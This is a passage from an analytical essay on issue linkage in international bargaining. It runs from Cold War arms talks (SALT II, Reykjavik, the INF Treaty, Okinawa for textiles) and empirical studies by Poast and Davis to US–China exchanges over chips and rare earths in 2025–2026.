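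FAS also argued that Washington could not credibly threaten to give up a treaty it wanted. Suppose that SALT II is worth 5 to each side and that Moscow gains 3 by intervening in Ethiopia. Moscow should stay out if it thinks the chance of losing the treaty by intervening is above 60 per cent. But once Soviet advisers are in Ethiopia, the United States would lose 5 by cancelling the treaty, and the advisers would still be there. Moscow can see this in advance, so it should put the chance of cancellation much lower. A government might still cancel the treaty so that its rival believes its next threat, but that is a large sacrifice when the treaty limits nuclear weapons aimed at its own cities.

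The third argument was that public linkage is self-fulfilling. If a president keeps saying that Soviet conduct in Africa will lose his treaty votes in the Senate, he gives senators a respectable reason to vote against it. FAS suspected that national security advisers made such statements publicly, rather than privately to the Russians, because stirring up opposition to SALT was part of the threat. It also noticed that officials' views on linkage depended on their jobs. The State Department denied linkage because it wanted to finish the negotiation, while the national security adviser invoked it to serve his other goals.

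Brzezinski replied that "we are not imposing linkages," but that Soviet exploitation of a local conflict might impose them. On this view, he was predicting a reaction that Americans would have whether or not he mentioned it. The Nixon administration had made the same defence in 1970, when it said the connection between events was "a fact of life" and not a negotiating tactic.

Arbatov disputed this in an article of 29 March 1978, which FAS also reprinted. He wrote that a government can shape the political atmosphere as well as suffer from it, and that the administration often kept quiet even though no one could answer the treaty's critics with more authority. He suspected that Washington was using the threat of a hostile Senate to "haggle" for one-sided concessions.

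Arbatov objected mainly that Washington was treating SALT as a favour to Moscow. He argued that the agreement served both countries equally and was no "peculiar bonus for the Soviet Union", so withholding it made no sense as a punishment. He added that détente had begun while the Vietnam War was "in full swing", and that if the two governments had waited for every dispute to end, they would still have been on the brink of a cold war. Arbatov was defending his own government, which had good reason to want an arms treaty and freedom to act in Africa. But the American arms control director, Paul Warnke, made a very similar argument a few days later. He said the United States should sign an arms agreement "if and only if" it advanced American security on its own merits, and never as a reward for good Soviet behaviour.

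Moscow practised linkage too. Brezhnev presented SALT as having a special place in détente, and FAS thought the Soviets expected a treaty to bring them general goodwill that they had not otherwise earned. It suggested that Carter break this connection by ratifying a sound treaty in a businesslike way, with no summits or bear hugs, and telling Moscow that its actions in Ethiopia had ruled out a broader improvement in relations. Unlike the loss of the treaty, this penalty would do the United States very little harm, so Moscow could believe that Washington would impose it. FAS also expected this approach to reassure conservatives who worried less about the details of the treaty than about the friendliness that came with it. Carter instead signed SALT II at a summit in Vienna in June 1979 and embraced Brezhnev afterwards.

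### The shelving of SALT II

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, before the Senate had voted on SALT II. The next month Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, and it never held a vote. George Shultz, later President Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2011) that Carter "shut down everything". Carter kept American athletes out of the Moscow Olympics, stopped arms control negotiations and even ended the annual visit to Washington by the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko.

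These measures did not get Soviet troops out of Afghanistan, where they stayed until 1989, and Carter may not have expected them to. He shelved SALT II partly to punish the Soviet Union and partly because he could not get the treaty ratified at the time.

The episode is the best support for Brzezinski's argument, because an invasion on that scale would have hurt the treaty in the Senate even if no official had ever mentioned linkage. But SALT II was in trouble before the invasion and might have failed without it. Arms Control Wonk credits the treaty's defeat to Jackson, Nitze and their allies in the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that campaigned against it. They objected mainly that it left the Soviet Union with too much missile power.

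Both governments nevertheless kept broadly to the limits in SALT II for several years without ratifying it. This suggests that Arbatov, Warnke and FAS were right that each side wanted limits on the other's missiles for its own sake, and that refusing to ratify the treaty was a poor way to punish Moscow.

### Shultz against linkage

Shultz discussed linkage in an address on relations with Moscow at the Rand/UCLA Center for the Study of Soviet International Behavior in Los Angeles on 18 October 1984. The Office of the Historian's *Talking Points for Secretary of State Shultz* lists the address. In a 2011 article, he gave two reasons for opposing linkage. It could encourage the Soviets to do something bad "just so they could agree to give it up" in return for something they wanted. It also put pressure on Washington, when the Soviets did something good, to tolerate something else that was wrong.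 Critics raised the first worry again in 2025, about releasing chips to end China's restrictions on rare earths.

Reagan had already taken this approach after September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Many members of his administration wanted him to break off contact. He let Shultz hold a planned meeting with Gromyko, which their interpreter called the most tumultuous he had ever seen, and sent American arms negotiators back to Geneva. *George Shultz, Nuclear Statecraft and the Vision for a World Free of Nuclear Weapons* (2021) helps explain why. Reagan wanted to win the contest with the Soviet Union but also to abolish nuclear weapons, and he did not regard arms control as a favour to Moscow.

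Moscow walked out of the talks anyway in November 1983, when NATO began deploying new American missiles in Europe. Arms talks can be kept separate from other disputes only if both sides do so. When Moscow agreed to return to Geneva, the Heritage Foundation's *Protecting U.S. Interests at the Geneva Umbrella Talks* argued that it did so mainly to stop the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a defence against nuclear missiles. Heritage wanted Washington to protect SDI and accept limits on other weapons only in a comprehensive package.

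### Reykjavik and the 1987 treaty

Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, came close to such a package at Reykjavik in October 1986. *U.S. Foreign Policy Achievements and Challenges* (1986), an official American address given a few days later, says that both sides accepted a 50 per cent cut in strategic nuclear arms over five years. According to its published abstract, the Americans were also willing to delay deploying SDI for ten years, but not to stop developing it. Gorbachev made the whole package depend on confining SDI research to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

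The package also included intermediate-range missiles, which could reach targets in Europe and Asia but could not cross the Atlantic. Before the summit, Gorbachev had said that an agreement on these missiles need not wait for a settlement on SDI, according to *Emulating Gromyko*, a Los Angeles Times opinion piece from that period. He tied them to SDI at Reykjavik, then dropped the link in February 1987. That December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

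The link between offensive missiles and missile defences was substantive both in 1971, when it succeeded, and at Reykjavik in 1986, when it failed. In both cases one side refused to limit one without limits on the other. In 1971 Moscow could accept a freeze on new missiles in order to restrain Safeguard. In 1986 Reagan would not give up SDI development for any cuts that Gorbachev offered, so including SDI blocked agreement on everything else. A real connection between two issues gives negotiators a reason to discuss them together, but does not guarantee an agreement.

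Separating the issues made the INF Treaty possible, but it does not explain why Moscow wanted the treaty. The historian Stephan Kieninger gives Shultz much of the credit for replacing linkage with a steady working relationship, but also stresses that NATO's missile deployment showed Western strength. That deployment gave Moscow something to bargain for within the same issue. In February 1988, Shultz said the Kremlin was re-examining its interests "as a result of necessity", as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Shultz Says U.S., Soviets May Be Nearing Better Ties*. A Soviet leadership under less strain might have kept the issues linked for years.

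Reagan signed the INF Treaty in 1987 while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan, although the same occupation had led Carter to shelve SALT II. The Soviet withdrawal began the following year. This counts against Nixon's claim that cooperation on arms could not last alongside conflict elsewhere, and against the fear that an arms agreement would take the pressure off Moscow to leave. It does not show that separating the issues brought the troops home.

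### How far the comparison with chips holds

Under SALT, each government gave up weapons, or the option to build them, and gained from the limits on the other. Arbatov could therefore reasonably say that SALT was no bonus for Moscow. Chip access, by contrast, is a benefit that one government grants to another, so a Chinese official could not reasonably say the same about permission to buy American chips.

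This makes it easier for Washington to threaten to withhold chips. In the earlier invented example, refusing chip access leaves Washington 4 better off, whereas abandoning SALT II would have left it 5 worse off. The threat becomes less convincing once Washington has traded chip access for something it wants. If it has traded chips for rare earths and come out 2 ahead, cancelling the deal over an unrelated quarrel would leave it 2 worse off, so Beijing can expect it to hesitate.

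Warnke thought Washington should accept an arms treaty if it improved American security and refuse it otherwise, regardless of how Moscow behaved. Applied to chips, this rule would forbid selling a dangerous chip in return for soybean purchases or good conduct over Taiwan, which is close to CSIS's position on export controls. Someone can therefore oppose both linking SALT to Soviet conduct in Ethiopia and trading chips for unrelated concessions, for the same reason.

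The closest Cold War equivalent to chip access is trade. Washington could grant or refuse most-favoured-nation status, and in 1975 Moscow chose to do without it rather than accept a public and humiliating condition. China might do the same if Congress wrote a condition about Taiwan into the law on chip exports. Unlike China, however, the Soviet Union had no product that American factories needed as urgently as they now need Chinese rare earths, so it could refuse a trade offer but could not easily retaliate in kind.

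An AI agreement would be much more like SALT, because both countries would accept limits and both would gain from the other's restraint. The 1978 arguments therefore apply to it nearly as strongly as they did to SALT. If Washington wanted such an agreement for its own safety, a threat to abandon it over Taiwan or farm purchases would be hard to believe and damaging to carry out. If the agreement were a treaty, it would also need senators' votes, unlike a chip licence, and they could cite the president's own warnings as reasons to reject it.

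The record is less clear about trading chips for limits on AI. That trade resembles the linkage between missiles and missile defences, since each part affects how dangerous the other is. In 1971 Nixon used that linkage to get a limit Moscow did not want to discuss, but at Reykjavik it held up an agreement both sides wanted. If Beijing would accept inspections of large training runs but refused every condition on its use of imported chips, Washington would have to decide whether to insist on both, as Nixon did, or accept the inspections alone.

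## Does adding issues make agreement more likely?

Linkage helped in some years of the US–Soviet talks and failed in others, but those talks involved only one pair of rivals. To learn whether linkage usually helps, researchers have to compare many negotiations, including those that failed. The political scientists Paul Poast and Christina Davis have tried this, Poast with military alliances before 1945 and Davis with farm trade between 1970 and 1999.

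### Trade offers in alliance negotiations

Signed treaties alone cannot show whether linkage works, because they leave out the talks that failed. If ten alliance treaties contain trade terms, the offer of trade may have secured all ten, or governments may have made the same offer in fifty other talks that collapsed. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) therefore combines a database of alliance treaties with a new list of failed alliance talks.

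Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, studied 308 alliance negotiations between 1815 and 1945, each with at least one European state. Of these, 181 produced an alliance and 127 did not. He took the failures from diplomatic histories. In 1877, for example, the British prime minister, Lord Beaconsfield, wanted Austria-Hungary as an ally against Russia and asked, "How much money do you want?", but got no alliance. Poast chose trade as the linked issue because governments usually negotiate it separately from alliances, so a negotiation that covers both probably reflects a deliberate link.

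He then matched each negotiation that included a trade offer with a similar one that did not, and compared how often the two groups reached agreement. He matched them on factors including the number of states involved, the size of the smallest army, whether the states shared borders and whether a major crisis was near.

Poast's doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, estimates that offering economic cooperation raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points in talks from 1860 to 1945. But historians may not have recorded every offer made in talks that failed, which would make these offers look more effective than they were. After allowing for such gaps, Poast puts the effect at 23 points at most.

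Even that figure is based on few cases. The 308 negotiations include only 12 offers of trade and 8 of aid, and some of the trade offers came before 1860. Governments may also have offered trade mainly to partners they already expected to sign, and matching corrects only for differences that appear in the data.

Between 1815 and 1859, trade offers seem to have lowered the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points, though Poast warns that the sample is small. He thinks this is because few governments wanted freer trade until Britain and France signed a major trade treaty in 1860. Before then, many foreigners suspected that free trade was a British scheme to ruin their industries. When Spain asked Britain in 1816 for help against rebels in its colonies, Britain demanded that Spain open the colonies to trade, and Spain refused.

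The same thing could happen with chips. An offer of chip access makes agreement more likely only if Beijing wants the chips and trusts the seller's motives. Beijing's caps on H200 purchases put that in doubt.

Poast also studied whether linked agreements last. *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013) examines buffer states, which lie between two rivals that have recently fought or are still fighting. Other governments hesitate to promise these states protection because they are so likely to be invaded. Buffer states whose alliances included trade terms suffered fewer invasions and occupations than other buffer states, and their allies less often broke the terms opportunistically. Trade may have given the allies a reason to keep their word, or the allies may have added trade terms only to alliances they already meant to honour.

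### Farm trade and the all-or-nothing package

Farmers in Japan and Europe fought to keep American food out, and their governments usually gave in. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, found that these governments were more likely to open their farm markets when an institution linked negotiations over farm goods to negotiations over industrial goods. A car maker has no reason to care about rice quotas when a negotiation covers only rice, but it will lobby for rice imports if the same agreement also opens foreign car markets and governments must accept both parts or neither.

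The evidence comes from about 270 cases, 156 with Japan and 114 with Europe. In *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, an earlier version of the study, Davis (2001) counted each commodity in each negotiation as a separate case and graded the result as no, minor or major liberalisation. She scored the strength of linkage from 0 to 3: 0 for talks on farm goods alone, 1 for loose multi-sector talks, 2 for the Tokyo Round of world trade talks (1973 to 1979), and 3 for the Uruguay Round (1986 to 1994) and for legal disputes that covered farm and industrial goods together.

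The Tokyo and Uruguay Rounds show what the score measures. The Tokyo Round ended in ten agreements, and governments could choose which to sign. Schoppa points out in *Agricultural Trade*, a review of Davis's later book, that agriculture was a side issue in that round. Europe refused to change its farm policy. The Uruguay Round was a package, or "single undertaking". Latin American governments made this believable in 1990 by walking out of a meeting in Brussels and refusing to negotiate on anything until they got a serious farm agreement. Japan later ended its ban on rice imports, and Europe agreed to cut its domestic farm subsidies by 20 per cent.

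Davis used a statistical model that also accounted for American threats, budget pressure and domestic politics. She concluded that strong linkage substantially raised the chance of major liberalisation and was the most important source of leverage for large reforms. Threats had mixed results. Europe compromised over oilseed subsidies after the United States threatened duties on European wine, but kept its ban on hormone-treated beef even after US sanctions.

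The 270 cases provide less evidence than 270 independent cases would, because about 47 of them come from the Uruguay Round. Anything else unusual about that round could look like an effect of linkage. Legal disputes also worked, at least with Japan, which only enlarged its beef quota after talks in 1971, 1978 and 1984 but abolished it in 1988 during a dispute under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. A ruling that a policy broke trade law was the strongest single influence on the outcome for Japan, but had no significant effect on Europe.

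Chip negotiations between Washington and Beijing have nothing like a single undertaking, the rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. Lutnick's condition for H20 sales was too vague to give Chinese companies much reason to lobby for a deal.

Linkage can also mobilise groups against useful policies. Davis's car makers pushed against farm protection, which cost consumers and taxpayers a good deal. If Washington traded chips for soybean purchases, American farmers would gain a reason to lobby for weaker chip controls, regardless of the controls' effect on national security. Groups that care about the second issue may also oppose linkage. In a working paper on trade and the environment, Boram Lee finds that environmental groups support a link to trade if they have outside ties that help them press for enforcement, and tend to oppose it if they do not. Advocates of limits on AI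 might likewise oppose a chips-for-limits deal that lacked inspections.

### How an added issue can spoil a deal

A government that offers to link issues can reveal how badly it wants an agreement. James Morrow made this argument about international crises in *Signaling Difficulties with Linkage in Crisis Bargaining* (1992), which Poast cites as a main reason to doubt that linkage works. A government that adds a concession may look weak, and its rival may then hold out for more.

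Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Washington is desperate to get magnets for American factories. Washington offers chips for rare earths, a deal worth 4 to China. Beijing could accept, or it could demand a further concession worth 2. A desperate Washington would agree to the demand, while a comfortable one would walk away and China would lose the 4. At even odds, demanding more gains China 1 on average and loses it 2, so Beijing should accept. But suppose a desperate government would make the offer 80 per cent of the time and a comfortable one only 20 per cent. Once Beijing sees the offer, it should put the chance of desperation at 80 per cent. Demanding more now gains 1.6 on average and loses 0.8, so Beijing should hold out.

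FAS made a cruder version of this argument in 1978 when it called linkage a sign of weakness. In the example, an offer reveals weakness to Beijing only if desperate governments make such offers more often than comfortable ones. Avoiding that signal may be another advantage of a fixed package like the Uruguay Round, where the agenda requires every government to link issues. The H20 deal did not have this advantage, since it followed directly from a shortage that China had caused.

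Requiring countries to link issues can make agreements less stable. Conconi and Perroni model countries that trade with each other, pollute across borders, and can sign separate agreements with different partners. Requiring every agreement to cover both trade and pollution sometimes has no effect or makes cooperation easier, but in other cases it destabilizes an agreement that would otherwise have held.

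A hypothetical case, much simpler than their model, shows one way that requiring countries to join both agreements or neither can do harm. A country gains 4 from a trade agreement and would lose 5 from cutting pollution. If it can choose each separately, it signs the trade agreement and stays out of the pollution agreement. If it must sign both or neither, signing both would leave it worse off by 1, so it signs neither, and its trading partners lose too. The same problem would arise with an AI agreement if Washington also required every member to guarantee mineral supplies. A country willing to accept inspectors but not the mineral terms would stay out.

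Linked punishments can also deter less than they appear to. The preprint *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* finds that linking separable issues helps because one agreement may be valuable enough to deter cheating on another as well. The benefit is larger when the issues are substitutes, so that having one makes up for lacking the other. The effect reverses when they are complements, so that each is worth more when combined with the other.

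American chips and chipmaking machines are partly substitutes for China, since Chinese developers could get computing power by buying chips or by making them. Losing both would hurt China more than the sum of losing each alone, so a threat to withhold both is strong. Chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory are closer to complements, because a Chinese company needs both to produce a good AI chip. Losing one already removes much of the other's value, so threatening to withhold the second adds little. The preprint suggests that governments may do better to assign complementary issues to separate, independent agencies. BIS could not currently serve as one of these agencies, because it answers to the president.

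### Okinawa for textiles

The Okinawa bargain is a useful case because Musgrave could reconstruct it from Nixon's tapes and transcripts of Kissinger's telephone calls. Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, had publicly promised to recover the island and wanted it back by 1972, without nuclear weapons. The United States wanted to keep the right to use its bases there for nuclear weapons. Nixon also wanted Japan to restrain its textile exports, mainly because southern mill owners had helped him win the presidency. He knew the economic case was poor. He asked in front of aides whether textiles were worth the trouble and answered "Not at all", but he thought he needed a win on textiles to stop Congress from passing much wider trade restrictions.

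Sato could not give way on textiles alone because the exporters were an important part of his coalition. Around May 1969, Nixon's advisers concluded that pressing either issue separately any further would achieve nothing, and Nixon decided to link them. Kissinger and Sato's private envoy, Kei Wakaizumi, then scripted a November summit. At the summit, Sato accepted the American terms on nuclear weapons and agreed to limit textile exports, but insisted that both concessions stay secret.

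He then failed to deliver the textile limits for almost two years because of opposition at home. The White House reminded him that the Senate still had to approve the return of Okinawa and that southern senators could defeat it. In August 1971 Nixon imposed a surtax on imports, and soon afterwards he told Japan's foreign minister that 15 October was the deadline for a friendly settlement. Japan signed the textile agreement that day, and the Senate approved the Okinawa treaty on 10 November.

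Nixon got Sato's promise by linking the return of Okinawa to limits on textile exports, but he also needed a surtax and a deadline to get the agreement. He was right to keep Okinawa until Japan had signed, because he could not easily have taken it back.

Nixon refused to use the same tactic on Taiwan and South Korea. In April 1971 Treasury Secretary John Connally suggested threatening to withdraw American forces from the exporting countries if they refused to limit their textile sales. Nixon and Kissinger rejected this at once. Nixon also ruled out an adviser's proposal to offer Taiwan two or three submarines as an inducement, because it would interfere with "another, much bigger game". He was secretly preparing his opening to Beijing, which Connally did not know about. He did not want a quarrel over textiles to disturb American policy on Taiwan.

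Canada sold the United States far more than these countries did, but Nixon had no similar leverage over it. Kissinger recognised that the United States would have to defend Canada in any case, so Nixon could not threaten to stop defending it.

Musgrave explains the pattern with his model of a president, a Congress and a foreign government. Only the president can make proposals, so he picks the package he likes best from those the other two would not veto. The president can also block a link between issues that others want, because he has a veto too and Congress cannot easily negotiate with foreign governments without him.

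In the example with two policies at ¾ and ¼, the president moved both to ½, his ideal. If Congress had made the proposal, it could have moved both to about 0.56, closer to its ideal of 1, and the foreign government would still have accepted. If the foreign government had made the proposal, it could have moved both to about 0.44. All three packages leave Congress and the foreign government at least as well off as before, but each party gains most when it makes the proposal.

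Musgrave also applies the model to the alliance between Britain and Japan, which Davis had studied in *Linkage Diplomacy*. Around 1910 Japan planned tariff increases that would have hurt British exporters. The British ambassador warned that public anger over the tariffs would affect the renewal of the alliance, and Japan gave British merchants better terms. Davis thought Britain had put the alliance at risk to win tariff concessions. Musgrave replies that Britain may have saved the alliance by getting terms Parliament could accept. The events fit either reading, so this case is weak evidence on whether linkage makes agreement more likely.

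Musgrave's model probably understates a president's freedom to trade chip access. A chip licence needs no vote in Congress, so he can choose a package that Congress considers worse than no deal. Congress can stop him only by passing a law, probably over his veto.

### How far the findings reach

Nearly all of this evidence comes from governments that were allies, potential allies or close trading partners. Poast argues that if linkage works for alliances, where a state's survival may be at stake, it should work for many other agreements. But trade with an ally makes it richer and better able to fight on the same side, while selling advanced chips to China strengthens a country that the United States may have to fight. High stakes therefore make an economic offer more attractive between allies but more dangerous between rivals.

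Poast also counts every signed alliance as a success, whether or not it was wise. If the chips turn out to do 8 units of harm, the hypothetical chips-for-rare-earths deal leaves the United States 2 units worse off, yet a study of this kind would count it as a success for linkage. Davis's measure is more informative about the result because it shows how far Japan or Europe opened its market, but it does not show what they received in return. A government therefore cannot use either study to judge whether a package is worth signing.

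Poast's result is better as evidence that a valued offer can help than as a guide to how much chips would raise the chance of an AI agreement. In the earlier example, holding chips back for an AI agreement made sense if the chance of reaching one was above 40 per cent. Suppose the chance is 10 per cent without chips. Adding Poast's 36 points would bring it to 46 per cent and justify waiting, while adding 23 would bring it to only 33. The decision would depend on how a researcher treated missing records of alliance talks that ended more than eighty years ago.

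None of these negotiations involved a good that was likely to become more important militarily after delivery. Beef and textiles do not gain military importance, and a government can withdraw a tariff cut if its partner misbehaves. Okinawa comes closest because the island had great military value. But when the United States gave up control of it, it kept its bases there and obtained a secret promise about nuclear weapons, so it lost much less than the transfer suggests. Remote access to chips in an American-controlled data centre would resemble the Okinawa deal more than a shipment of chips to China would.

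## What the United States and China exchanged over chips, 2025–2026

Most research on linkage covers allies and trading partners. The United States and China are rivals, and each makes something the other's factories need. Between April 2025 and December 2026, they bargained over chips several times. Sometimes they traded one restriction for another, and sometimes Washington withheld a measure Beijing would have resented.

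| Episode | What Washington did | What Beijing did | Who links the two | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 chip, April–August 2025 | Banned sales, agreed to resume them, then took 15 per cent of revenue | Let rare-earth magnets flow again | Lutnick, Bessent and David Sacks | Very few H20 sales; new rare-earth controls in October |
| Chip-design software, to July 2025 | Restricted it, then lifted the restriction | The same rare-earth supplies | Lutnick, indirectly | China kept funding its own software |
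| Truce, October 2025 | Suspended the rule on affiliates of blacklisted firms; cut tariffs | Suspended its October rare-earth controls and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | Both governments | Extended to 10 January 2027 |
| H200 chip, from December 2025 | Licensed sales with a 25 per cent charge | No known concession | Disputed | Beijing limited imports; Nvidia stopped shipping |
| Delayed controls, 2026 | Held back blacklistings and tougher chip limits | Kept the truce going | Reuters' sources, Representative Meeks and, in part, Trump | Washington tightened one control in November |
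| Overseas data centres, November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' remote access | Threatened countermeasures, then extended its minerals suspension | China's commerce ministry | Truce still in force in early December |

### The H20 and the design software

The evidence of linkage is clearest for the H20 deal, because the officials who made it said the chip was part of the bargain over magnets. Nvidia had estimated that the ban would cost it $15 billion in revenue, but after the deal, H20 sales came to only about $50 million in the quarter it reported in November 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Large orders never arrived, which the summary attributes to geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

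If Beijing released magnets mainly to get the H20, it made that concession for a chip that Chinese companies then hardly bought. It may have changed its mind about the chip, or it may have cared more about Washington's other offers that summer, including lower tariffs and the return of chip-design software.

Engineers use that software to lay out a chip's circuits before manufacturing, so Chinese companies need it or a substitute to design rivals to Nvidia's products. The restriction therefore hindered China's effort to replace American chips, whereas the H20 ban helped that effort by giving Chinese chips a larger market. The evidence that Washington traded the software for rare earths is less direct. It consists mainly of Lutnick's promise in June to lift countermeasures once rare earths flowed, and the end of the software restriction in July.

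The magnets deal removed the restrictions each government had imposed in the spring but left both free to impose new ones. On 9 October 2025, twelve weeks after Lutnick and Bessent described the H20 trade, Beijing announced much broader controls on rare earths in response to Washington's new rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

### A rule for a rule

The October truce is the simplest of the six exchanges. Washington shelved the rule on subsidiaries, and Beijing shelved the controls it had imposed in response, according to CNA's November 2026 analysis *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

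Beijing suspended both its response to that rule and an older export ban. The Business Times' *China suspends ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony to US* reports that Beijing paused the October controls on certain rare earths and lithium battery materials, and two days later suspended a December 2024 ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and weapons. Beijing had imposed that ban in retaliation for the Biden administration's chip controls.

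The H20 deal mostly returned the two countries to where they had been at the start of 2025. The truce also gave American buyers access to minerals they had lacked even then, because the older minerals ban was already in force when Trump took office. Beijing got lower tariffs, relief from the subsidiaries rule and, according to CSIS, an effective pause in new American export controls.

But Beijing kept several export controls despite the suspension. Exporters still needed government approval for each sale, which, as Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* notes, let Beijing decide how much to supply. It could slow shipments without breaking the truce or announcing anything. The separate ban on sales to American military users also stayed in force. Beijing paused its October rare-earth controls but still required the licences it had imposed on seven rare earths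 in April.

This may explain why the two governments still disagree about whether China kept its word. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports Washington's complaint that Beijing had not kept its promise to ease rare-earth supplies to American companies. Such a promise is hard to check when a government can approve some applications and leave others waiting, as Washington can also do with chip licences.

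### H200 sales

In December 2025 Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, and in January BIS stopped presuming it would refuse applications to export the chip to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports could not reduce the supply available to American customers, and shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold in the United States. Buyers had to follow screening procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

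The testing requirement also gave the government a way to collect its money. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States for testing before it can send them to China, and the government charges a 25 per cent tariff when they enter. An import tariff avoids the most obvious legal objection to the 15 per cent share of H20 revenue, which was that it looked like a tax on exports.

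Washington then approved far more chips than reached China. By May 2026 it had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and in July Reuters reported that it had also cleared a unit of ZTE and two other firms. That month Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Yet Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

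Beijing restricted the chips more tightly than Washington did. In August, Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first H200s, approving imports case by case. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland.

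Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason or duration. Bessent blamed weak demand. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes him describing "a paucity of orders" from China as it tried to build its own chips, an effort he thought was "probably many years behind". Chinese companies may well have wanted more chips than they ordered, because Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries a Reuters report, notes that they faced growing domestic demand for computing power while Beijing restricted imports.

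Beijing probably gave nothing in exchange for the H200. The same Reuters report calls the licensing arrangement an agreement "negotiated by Washington and Beijing", and the announcement followed a meeting between Trump and Xi. But the report names no Chinese concession, and the Carnegie Endowment found none. Beijing also later stopped the chips at its own border, which it would have had little reason to do if it had made concessions to get them.

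### Controls that waited for summits

A government can also make a concession by not acting. In June 2026 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the Commerce Department had held off blacklisting more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker ChangXin. According to the report, the department wanted to avoid raising tension with Beijing.

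The public record fits the report. Meeks told Kessler in July that the department had added no Chinese company to the Entity List since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. At its 2024 rate, BIS would have added roughly 200 in those nine months. Kessler replied that it was important to enforce the existing list, which is a fair point but doesn't explain why additions stopped.

Trump met Xi in May, September and November, so officials could nearly always point to an upcoming summit as a reason to avoid trouble with Beijing. In November reporters asked Trump about divisions in his administration over how hard to press China. "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there," he answered, and CNA cites American media reports that he had put off tougher chip limits. A president is unlikely to come much closer to confirming that chip limits are delayed for the sake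 of summits. Still, the summits may not explain every delay. Bessent complained that month that Lutnick's Commerce Department was slow to restrict certain Nvidia exports, and the department may have had its own reasons.

Beijing promised nothing specific in return, but it kept its rare-earth controls suspended and extended the truce. Both governments still took other measures against each other. In August 2026, Beijing tightened export controls on drones, opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American organisations on a countermeasures list. *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (于, 2026, China Daily) presents these steps as a response to a series of US restrictions on Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry says the US Federal Communications Commission has taken more than 20 hostile measures since the Busan meeting, according to *China firmly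 opposes US 'business risk advisory'* (Global Times).

China did not bring back its October rare-earth controls in response to any of these American actions. Beijing may have been reserving those controls, its strongest weapon, for the export controls it objected to most. If so, Washington got something real in return for holding back on blacklistings. It is equally possible that Beijing would have tolerated a few dozen new listings, as it tolerated the telecoms measures, and that Washington gave them up for nothing. Outsiders cannot tell which is true because Washington never tested how Beijing would respond to new listings.

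The harm from waiting depends on the company. BIS can blacklist ChangXin just as easily next year, but it can't recover any tools or components the company buys before then.

### The November rule

The United States broke this pattern on 16 November 2026, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen, when BIS issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls by renting computing power in other countries (BIS, 2026; press release dated 15 November). Until then, BIS had mainly controlled where the chips went rather than who used them remotely.

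According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's raw speed. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is less than 1 per cent of the H200s that Washington had reportedly licensed for a single large Chinese company.

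The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't get under the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. It also applies after chips are delivered. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer, it needs new permission. Shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries that the US government considers smuggling risks need a licence in any case, with an exemption for companies based in the United States.

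These limits could hurt China. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of the country's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, as reported in Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The limits might also apply to some of the H200s that Beijing had told Chinese companies to keep abroad, if those chips ended up in data centres the rule covers.

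One of two possible readings of the timing is that Washington wanted something new to bargain with. BIS emphasised that the rule was written by the National Security Council and Bessent's Treasury, which had handled much of the trade negotiation. The timetable also leaves room for a deal. The rule took effect on 19 November, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February, to get a licence. Both deadlines fall after the truce expires.

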